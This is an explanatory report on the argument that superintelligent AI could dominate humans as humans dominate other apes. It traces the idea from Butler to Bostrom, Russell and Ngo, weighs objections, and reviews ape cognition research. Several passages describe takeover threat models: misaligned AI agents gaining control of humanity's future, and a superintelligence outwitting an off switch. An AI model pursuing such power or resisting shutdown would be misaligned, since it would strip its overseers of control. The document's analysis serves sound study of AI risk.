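# The argument that superintelligence is dangerous because humans dominate other apes

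## The argument from apes to superintelligent machines

Humans are more intelligent than gorillas, chimpanzees and the other great apes, and now largely decide what happens to them, including how much forest they keep and whether anyone may hunt them. By the same reasoning, a machine far more intelligent than humans might come to decide what happens to humans. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this worry the gorilla problem. Richard Ngo, an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, named it the second species argument, because humans would become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

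The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a typical short version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Human brains can do some things that the brains of other animals cannot, and humans owe their dominant position to this difference. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence could therefore become extremely powerful, perhaps beyond human control. Humans would then depend on what the machine did, just as gorillas now depend on what humans do.

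Most of the dispute is about whether the comparison alone gives a reason to fear extinction or a permanent loss of control. It may instead need further premises that people leave out when they state the argument briefly.

### Terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Fitch starts from this definition in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it beats humans in only one domain. The definition covers only performance, so a superintelligence need not be conscious or have a body, and the definition does not specify what it would want, if anything.

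Power, here, means the ability to bring about what one wants, including against the wishes of others.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if billions of people lived under it. Disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future, whether or not humans go extinct. Gorillas are disempowered in this sense, though they are not extinct, and so would people be if they lived comfortably as the wards of machines. Whether that outcome would also be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential one thinks would be lost along with its influence.

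### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The capability premise: people can build AI systems far more intelligent than humans, and probably will.
2. The explanation premise: humans hold power over other apes because humans are more intelligent.
3. The transfer premise: something far more intelligent than humans would therefore gain comparable power over humans.
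4. The stakes premise: if it had that power, there would be a serious chance that it used it in ways catastrophic for humans.

The conclusion is that building such systems carries a serious risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Denying the capability premise means holding that machines will stay near or below the human level, or that people will choose not to build anything beyond it. Denying the explanation premise means crediting human dominance to something other than intelligence, such as knowledge and tools accumulated over generations. Someone who denies the transfer premise accepts that intelligence raised humans above apes but doubts that it would raise a machine above humans. Someone who denies the stakes premise can accept that the machine would have complete power over humanity and still expect it to do no great harm.

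The explanation premise is a claim about the past, and it matters only because it supports the transfer premise. If it were false, a superintelligence might still gain power over humans, for instance because it worked very fast or ran as millions of copies, but the apes would no longer be a reason to expect this. The first three premises already lead to a world in which humans hold roughly the position of gorillas. If that position is bad in itself, the case that superintelligence is dangerous depends little on the fourth premise, but the case that it could cause extinction depends heavily on it.

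Shorter versions tend to blur this last point. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki entry by Katja Grace and two co-authors ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), sets the argument out in three steps. First, humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. Second, it follows that if another "species" with better abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future, and most of the future's value will be lost too. Third, AI will be that species. One can accept the second step's claim about control but reject its claim about value, as the earliest writer on the subject came close to doing.

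### What has happened to the apes

Biologists count humans among the great apes, along with gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. There are more than eight billion humans and probably a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Nearly all gorillas are western lowland gorillas, about 316,000 of which live in the forests of central Africa. Eastern lowland gorillas number only in the thousands. Mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s and, after strong conservation efforts, number around 1,000, according to the online publication Information Matters. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the standard list of threatened species, classes both gorilla species as critically endangered and chimpanzees as endangered.

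Hunting, habitat loss and disease account for most of the decline. People hunt apes for meat and also catch them in snares set for other animals. Farmers, loggers and miners clear the forest, and the roads they cut let hunters in. Ebola has killed thousands of gorillas and chimpanzees in central Africa since the 1990s, and apes catch respiratory infections from human visitors.

Gorillas declined because hunters wanted meat or money and farmers wanted fields, not because humanity campaigned against them. Hunters do mean to kill individual gorillas, so "side effect" describes the decline of the species better than it describes each death. But no one needed to hate gorillas, or even think about them much, for their numbers to fall. This helps people who use the comparison, because they don't have to imagine a machine that hates humans. AI Impacts describes human dominance in the same way, saying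 that where humans and other animals want the same land, the humans tend to get it.

Other facts about apes support the argument less well. Gorillas still exist, and the mountain gorilla has recovered because some humans wanted it to. Commenting on Bostrom's use of the example, the physicist Gleiser (2014) pointed to the tension between clandestine hunting and efforts to preserve the animals. Some humans poach gorillas and others pay rangers to stop the poaching, so humans do not act towards gorillas as a single agent with a single aim, and the gorillas' prospects depend on which side does better. Ebola also spread among apes without any human deciding that it should, though humans decide whether anything is done about it. The apes' situation is therefore strong evidence that a less powerful species can come to depend on a more powerful one, but much weaker evidence about how the dependent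 species will fare.

### How the comparison took shape

The underlying idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Butler later developed its ideas into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon*. In the letter, he described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He wrote that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race", and he predicted that "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

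Butler thought people would become to machines what domestic animals such as horses and dogs are to people. They would lose power but would probably be better off for it, because the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. Butler saw that this protection might not last, since machines might one day reproduce without human help, and he ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, as the tone is at least half joking. His account is unusual beside later versions because the machines win without outwitting anyone. People spend more and more of their lives tending machines until they can no longer do without them. Butler argued that if destroying the machines has already become impossible, the servitude has already begun.

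Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the subject on BBC radio in May 1951. If a machine could think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" This time Turing compared machines with pigs and rats, which might in theory also overtake humans. Nobody worries about pigs and rats, because people have lived beside them for ages without seeing them grow much cleverer, but Turing called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote". In that broadcast Turing was thinking mostly of the harm to human pride. People would "feel greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. In another talk from about the same year, Turing went further and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler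 had described in *Erewhon*.

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, introduced the possibility of extinction to the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a better-known passage from 1965, which Bostrom quotes in full, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself and leave human intelligence far behind. It could be the last invention people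 ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Neither passage mentions animals. Good was arguing for what this report calls the capability premise, and treated control as a proviso. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the proviso much too relaxed. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, and that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are "the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Apes appear only as the last of these three examples. Vinge named physical extinction as one possible outcome but doubted that it was the most frightening, and told readers to think of all the different ways humans relate to animals.

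Bostrom explained why humans are not the tools of other species, which Vinge had not done, and this explanation premise has been part of the argument ever since. On Bostrom's account, fairly small changes in the size and organization of the brain made humans much more capable thinkers after their line split from that of the other great apes. No other species comes close to humans at abstract thought, communicating complicated ideas, or passing knowledge to the next generation. These abilities led to technology, agriculture and industry.

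In his talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom made the same argument more vividly by showing the audience the faces of Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 word-symbols, and Edward Witten, a leading physicist. About 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor. Complicated biological mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so whatever separates Witten's brain from Kanzi's cannot be very complicated. Yet it took humans from using broken branches to building intercontinental missiles. Bostrom inferred that another change in what does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. The generation count puts a rough limit on how complicated the biological difference can be, but it doesn't show that the next change would have effects as large as the last one.

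A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet the fate of Kanzi and his kind depends more on what humans do than on what the apes do themselves. Bostrom expected the objection that if a machine started to do something terrible, people would just shut it off. He first answered by updating Butler's point about dependence, asking where the off switch to the internet is. Then, in what has become one of the best-known lines in the debate, he asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals had ever "flicked the off switch to humanity", though both had reason to. Humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would be much better at that than humans are.

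This only partly answers Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments. Chimpanzees never had a switch to flick, or any notion that they might want one, whereas the builders of a machine would start out able to turn it off. The remark does illustrate that a switch is of little use against an opponent who has thought about it first. Bostrom concluded from it only that people should not be confident they have the matter under control. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing the book, had reported an advantage that Bostrom saw for humans and that no ape ever had: "we get to make the first move."

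Russell named the comparison the gorilla problem in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). The passage, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reprints, begins some ten million years ago, when the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Russell imagines asking today's gorillas how they feel about this, and says they would take a very negative view because their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, Russell recalled lacking a good understanding in 1994 of exactly why people would fail to keep control of AI systems. Russell also called the analogies with gorillas and with alien civilizations inexact, since gorillas did not consciously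 design humans.

### Adding agency and goals

All these writers knew that a powerful machine is only dangerous if it does something dangerous. In the 2015 talk, Bostrom discussed the machine's preferences separately, saying "here it gets trickier". In the book, he deals with them through the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (very different goals give reasons to pursue some of the same means, such as resources). But when Bostrom and Russell make the comparison itself, they usually mention only that the machine is more intelligent.

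Ngo put the missing parts into the premises. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, begins with the familiar version: intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, this gives them more control over the world than any other species has, and AIs will eventually be better at the tasks by which humans keep that control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do.) Ngo found this plausible and worth taking very seriously, but thought it relied on several vague concepts and intuitions. The version Ngo went on to defend is that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all of the following:

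- People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
- Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will be misaligned with human ones, meaning that they aim at outcomes people would not want and that compete with what people do want.
- The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The first of these is the capability premise, and the last is the outcome that the transfer premise predicts. The middle two have no counterpart in Russell's version of the gorilla story, seemingly because they are easy to overlook in animals. Every ape, humans included, is an agent with its own goals. But a machine could, at least in principle, answer questions better than any human without pursuing any goals, which would satisfy Ngo's first claim but not the second. Someone who reasons directly from "more intelligent than us" to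 "in charge of us" assumes without argument that such machines will be agents, as apes are.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, added a motive to the argument in a blog post that AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing, in this case to be the dominant species, and only one can have it. This assumes that a machine would want dominance, which is much of what needs to be shown.

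A version with only one premise appears in *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has elsewhere laid out a much longer argument in six premises. The premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith says something like this when there is time for only two sentences on AI risk, and sometimes adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. Carlsmith calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" and an intuition pump, meaning a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. Carlsmith writes "more powerful" where Bostrom and Russell write "more intelligent", and so assumes what the explanation and transfer premises are meant to establish. Carlsmith also objects that the story of two species in conflict leaves out most of the ways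 in which one kind of mind can meet another.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw the most pessimistic conclusion. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that literally everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They also begin with intelligence as the special power that distinguishes humans from other animals, but much of their case concerns how developers train AI systems and why that process would produce goals nobody chose. They need this further argument because power over another species doesn't necessarily lead to its extinction. Humans have had power over gorillas for a very long time, and gorillas still exist.

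## Whether anything could be far more intelligent than humans

The analogy with gorillas holds only if a machine could be much more intelligent than humans. Some critics think nothing could be. They argue either that "more intelligent than humans" has no clear meaning or that humans already have the highest kind of intelligence there is.

### Many abilities

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, so it makes no sense to rank all minds on a single scale, with machines above humans. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Squirrels find thousands of nuts weeks after burying them, and bats navigate in the dark by echo.

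Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but argues that it can still be ranked. Houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. Because the mansion is better in nearly every respect, it hardly matters how much weight a buyer gives to each. A large cold house and a small warm one would be much harder to compare. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is closer to the mansion case, since it requires greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains.

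For more on such objections, Carlsmith refers readers to a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has several dimensions. A giraffe is taller than a hippopotamus but lighter, yet a cargo ship is larger than both.

The objection is stronger against a machine that is far ahead of people in some domains and behind them in others. The question of whether such a machine is "more intelligent than humans" has no good answer, and it is more useful to ask which abilities it has. Carlsmith's own argument requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion.

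### Brains and computers

Carlsmith thinks human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because the brain works under constraints that have nothing to do with thinking as such. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. It has around 100 billion neurons, with somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion connections among them. Carlsmith, partly following Bostrom, compares it with computers:

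| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | A neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second | A processor can run at about 2 billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster |
| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second for optical signals, roughly a million times faster |
| Size | Has to fit in the skull | A supercomputer can fill a warehouse |
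| Copying and editing | Very hard | Much easier |

These ratios compare parts, so they don't carry over directly to whole minds. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and billions of neurons work at once, so a computer with a clock ten million times faster doesn't necessarily think ten million times faster. Fast hardware also needs a program that thinks well, and the calculator doesn't have one.

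If people had a program that could do what a good scientist does, they could run it on more or faster hardware, or make a million copies of it. They can't do either with a human scientist. A human expert takes about 25 years to raise and train, and most of what the expert knows is lost at death. Copying alone would therefore be a large advantage, even if no copy were cleverer than a person.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives an evolutionary reason to expect that something could be more intelligent than humans. He suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since they started one about as soon as they were able to. There has been little time since then for evolution to make them better at it. Humans are therefore unlikely to be at the top of the range of possible intelligence, though this gives little indication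 of how far above them the range extends.

### Headroom

How far a machine could outperform humans also depends on the task. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and points out that some tasks have almost none. A careful human never loses at tic-tac-toe, so even a perfect player can't do better. Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, so a superhuman designer could improve them only slightly.

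Other tasks leave little room to outperform humans because they are too hard for anyone. The weather is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about a week. More intelligence would not help much, because a cleverer forecaster has to start from the same measurements. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

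Grace expects a lot of headroom in four kinds of task:

- Contests, where any improvement helps so long as it puts one side ahead of the other.
- Work where thinking time is the bottleneck and doing it twice as fast is twice as good.
- Tasks where there is reason to think the best possible performance is far beyond anything yet seen, as may be true of chess.
- Tasks that humans do by very inefficient methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would overtake them. Grace's own intuitions about macroeconomics seem to be borrowed from intuitions about water.

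Grace's guess is that there is a lot of headroom in the domains that matter, "but it isn't obvious".

Contests matter most for the ape comparison, because power includes getting one's way against the wishes of others, and for that a machine only has to be better than its opponents. Grace notes that a contest can leave plenty of room to outperform opponents while nobody ends up better off. If superhuman prosecutors face superhuman defence lawyers, the verdicts may be much the same as before. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if people have machines of the same quality on their side.

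It is much less clear whether predicting and steering human affairs is more like chess or more like the weather. If it is like chess, a machine could plan many moves further ahead than any politician or general. If it is like the weather, then, as Grace suggests, uncertainty would overwhelm any scheme that was much more complicated than the ones people already attempt. Nobody has good evidence on this, and a large part of the capability premise depends on it. (Fields such as medicine, where progress also waits on experiments, have a further limit that thinking can't remove.)

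### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, denies that machines could have a higher kind of intelligence than humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch starts from the fact that some systems gain unlimited reach by crossing a threshold. Tally marks become unusable for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Similarly, once a computer passes a fairly low threshold, it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

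Deutsch thinks humans crossed a threshold when they became able to create new explanations. He calls them "universal explainers" because they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A machine might reach an explanation sooner or hold more of it in memory, but on his view these are the only differences, and humans can make up for both by using computers. A machine therefore could not surpass humans in the way that humans surpass chimpanzees, which cannot create new explanations.

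If Deutsch is right, the ape comparison has a serious problem, because a superintelligence would differ from people only in degree. The usual reply is that greater speed and memory would be enough to make it dangerous. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out a chess program by hand and beat the world's best player. But if the program examines ten million positions before it moves, and the person works through one a minute without a break, the first move takes 19 years. Likewise, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. The person might eventually understand everything the machine had done, but too late to do anything about it.

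Universality also doesn't determine who wins when humans compete. On Deutsch's account, a bright ten-year-old is as much a universal explainer as a Supreme Court judge, but the judge would be much better at arguing a legal case.

The point about using computers is harder to answer. Grace similarly argues that "human-level" is a moving target, because the fair comparison is with people who have the best available AI tools. An AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 who had an image generator. Using such tools keeps the gap small as long as the human adds something to what the tool does. Once the tool does nearly all the thinking, waiting for a human to follow its work mostly slows it down.

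### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that humans are highly specialised and that their generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

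Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that, given enough time, memory and data, a system with the right architecture can in theory learn anything computable, and that human brains and today's large AI models approximate such a system. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

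LeCun and three co-authors, including Goldfeder and Wyder, answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans have neither universal intelligence, which they define as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, nor general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, which is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. In their view, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny part of all possible problems, and they seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

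A simple calculation proves that human intelligence is not universal. Sixty on-off switches have about 10^18 possible settings, so an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no for each setting takes about 10^18 bits to write down. A brain has at most about 10^15 connections, so it couldn't store most such rules even if each connection held a hundred bits. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and nobody would want to learn them, so the calculation does little to show that human intelligence is narrow in any way that matters.

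Neither side of this dispute gives much support to people who deny the capability premise. If LeCun is right, humans are a poor guide to what is possible. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Hassabis thinks that AI matching human generality is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. LeCun doubts that language models will reach that level, but his main answer to people who fear superintelligence is that being intelligent does not imply wanting to dominate.

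The paper does raise a difficulty for the "virtually all domains" part of Bostrom's definition. It argues that specialised systems should beat general ones, because a system that spreads limited resources over many tasks has less for each. It also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But the theorem applies to chimpanzees as much as to humans, and humans are still much better at most problems in the actual world. The point about resources is stronger, and suggests that the best chess player will always be a chess program. But a superintelligence only has to be much better than humans, not the best possible player of anything, and it could use the chess program when it needed one.

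### What a mathematical proof shows

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

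So in at least one demanding intellectual field, it was possible to do better than the best humans had in 35 years. It is harder to say how much better. In 2022, Grace imagined a similar case, in which several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Adding more people who can solve 9s doesn't help, so humanity as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one is only slightly better than the best human, yet it has surpassed all of human society. One famous proof is therefore equally consistent with a modest lead over the best mathematicians and a huge one.

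The proof also doesn't refute Deutsch, provided that mathematicians can come to understand it. It is weak evidence about other domains, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A computer can check whether a proof is right, so a system can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, without running experiments or waiting for people to react. There is no such quick and certain test for persuading a parliament or running a company. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, described the models of 2026 as strong at code and mathematics, with reasoning that keeps getting more general. If that continues, the strengths may spread to other domains, but the proof alone falls far short of showing superior performance in "virtually all domains".

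### An attempt to measure the gap

If people could measure how far a machine was ahead of them, they could also set a limit. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested using perplexity as the measure, which was the idea of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

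Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Averaging the negative logarithm of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next yields the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(next token, given the text so far), over N tokens

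With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a coin toss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of the seemingly separate work in AI is a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, something close to a single quantity lies behind the many abilities.

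OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. But the measure seems to miss a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them.

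Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning, in which developers train models on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists Kaplan's examples. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on the index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

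The two measures therefore ranked the intelligence of GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders in 2025, which is a practical example of Kelly's objection. The index isn't neutral either, because combining many abilities into a single score requires choosing how much weight to give each one.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Differences in how models split text into tokens also make it hard to compare companies. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers Anthropic's loss. Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather use several measures together, including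 overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Another weakness of perplexity as a measure of how far AI exceeds humans is that no score marks human-level intelligence. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models. By this measure, AI passed humans years before anyone called it superintelligent. Nobody knows which abilities go with which score, either. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

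A limit could still be useful without any of this, just as a speed limit is useful to people who can't say exactly which speed kills. It would also be relevant to the second half of the capability premise, that people probably will build such systems, since Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But a cap on perplexity alone would probably not stop anyone from building them. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap that everyone obeyed would at most halve the speed of progress.

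## Why humans came to dominate other apes

The explanation premise is that humans hold power over other apes because they are more intelligent. Some people who study human evolution think this seemingly obvious explanation leaves out the main cause.

The simplest account is that humans have better brains than other apes, and individual humans used those brains to work out how to make spears, then farms, then guns. A human brain is roughly three times as large as another great ape's, which might help humans remember better, learn faster and plan further ahead. Bostrom's version of the argument mostly relies on this account, though he also mentions the human ability to pass on knowledge.

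The rival account attributes human dominance mostly to cumulative culture, which is knowledge, tools and institutions that build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard University, defends it in the book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Human children start from what their parents knew, while chimpanzees learn some things from one another but rarely improve on them and pass on the improvements.

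In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call a population that shares ideas in this way a "collective brain". They reject the "Great Brain" theory, in which inventions come from the processing power of individual minds. They note that several people independently came up with each of calculus, the telephone and natural selection, and infer that the ideas needed for each were already in circulation and that no single genius was essential.

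### The same tests for apes and toddlers

The two accounts make different predictions about small children. If humans are more intelligent in general, children should beat apes by about the same margin at every task. If humans are specialists in learning from one another, children too young for school should beat apes only at social tasks.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each of them did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours spread over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six were about other individuals, such as following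 someone's gaze or working out what they were trying to do. The average shares of correct responses were:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
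| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest in social learning, where the experimenter first demonstrated how to solve a problem. In one such task, Scientific American reported, the children copied the experimenter and quickly got food out of a tube, while the apes bit, scratched and pummelled it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural account and did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

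The averages make the pattern look neater than it was. Social learning made up a third of the social score but had only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie in causality depends even more heavily on one task. Children beat chimpanzees at three of the four causality tasks, such as using noise to locate a reward. They did much worse at the fourth, a single trial in which they had to fetch a reward with a stick (23% against 74%), which evened out the averages.

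Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, of which other people's thoughts are one example. That ability would be much closer to general intelligence than a talent for copying is.

The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, while the children were not yet three. Adult humans would have done far better, but nobody could tell how much of their lead came from their brains rather than from decades of language and schooling. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children to avoid this problem, so their test can't detect any advantage in individual reasoning that develops later in childhood.

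The tests may also be too crude to detect the advantages of a larger brain. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports a similar result. Perhaps brain size matters less than people assume, but if the tests barely distinguish apes from monkeys or ravens, the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is less surprising.

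### How well apes reason

Chimpanzees beat adult humans at a few narrow mental tasks. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) gives two of Henrich's examples. Trained chimpanzees are often better than people at recalling, in order, the positions of digits that flashed briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees are also quicker to find the best strategy in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. Practice explains at least part of the chimpanzees' advantage in the memory task, since Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who practised it could do about as well as the most famous chimpanzee performer.

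Newer experiments have narrowed the gap in a more important ability, changing one's mind for good reasons. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, gave chimpanzees evidence about where a reward was, then conflicting evidence. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the new evidence was weaker and changed it when the new evidence was stronger. Schleihauf and colleagues think the animals were weighing the conflicting evidence, which many people had considered a hallmark of human rationality.

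Apes look less capable in other recent results. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025) describes a puzzle with two pairs of cups and one reward in each pair. The experimenter shows the ape what is in one cup. If the cup is empty, the reward must be in the other cup of that pair, so the ape should never switch to the other pair. If it contains the reward, the ape should always switch. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch about 66% of the time. The apes switched in 60% of trials after seeing an empty cup and in 69% after seeing a reward, barely better than chance. An earlier group of chimpanzees had done better, at 52% and 85%, but most adult humans would find the puzzle trivial.

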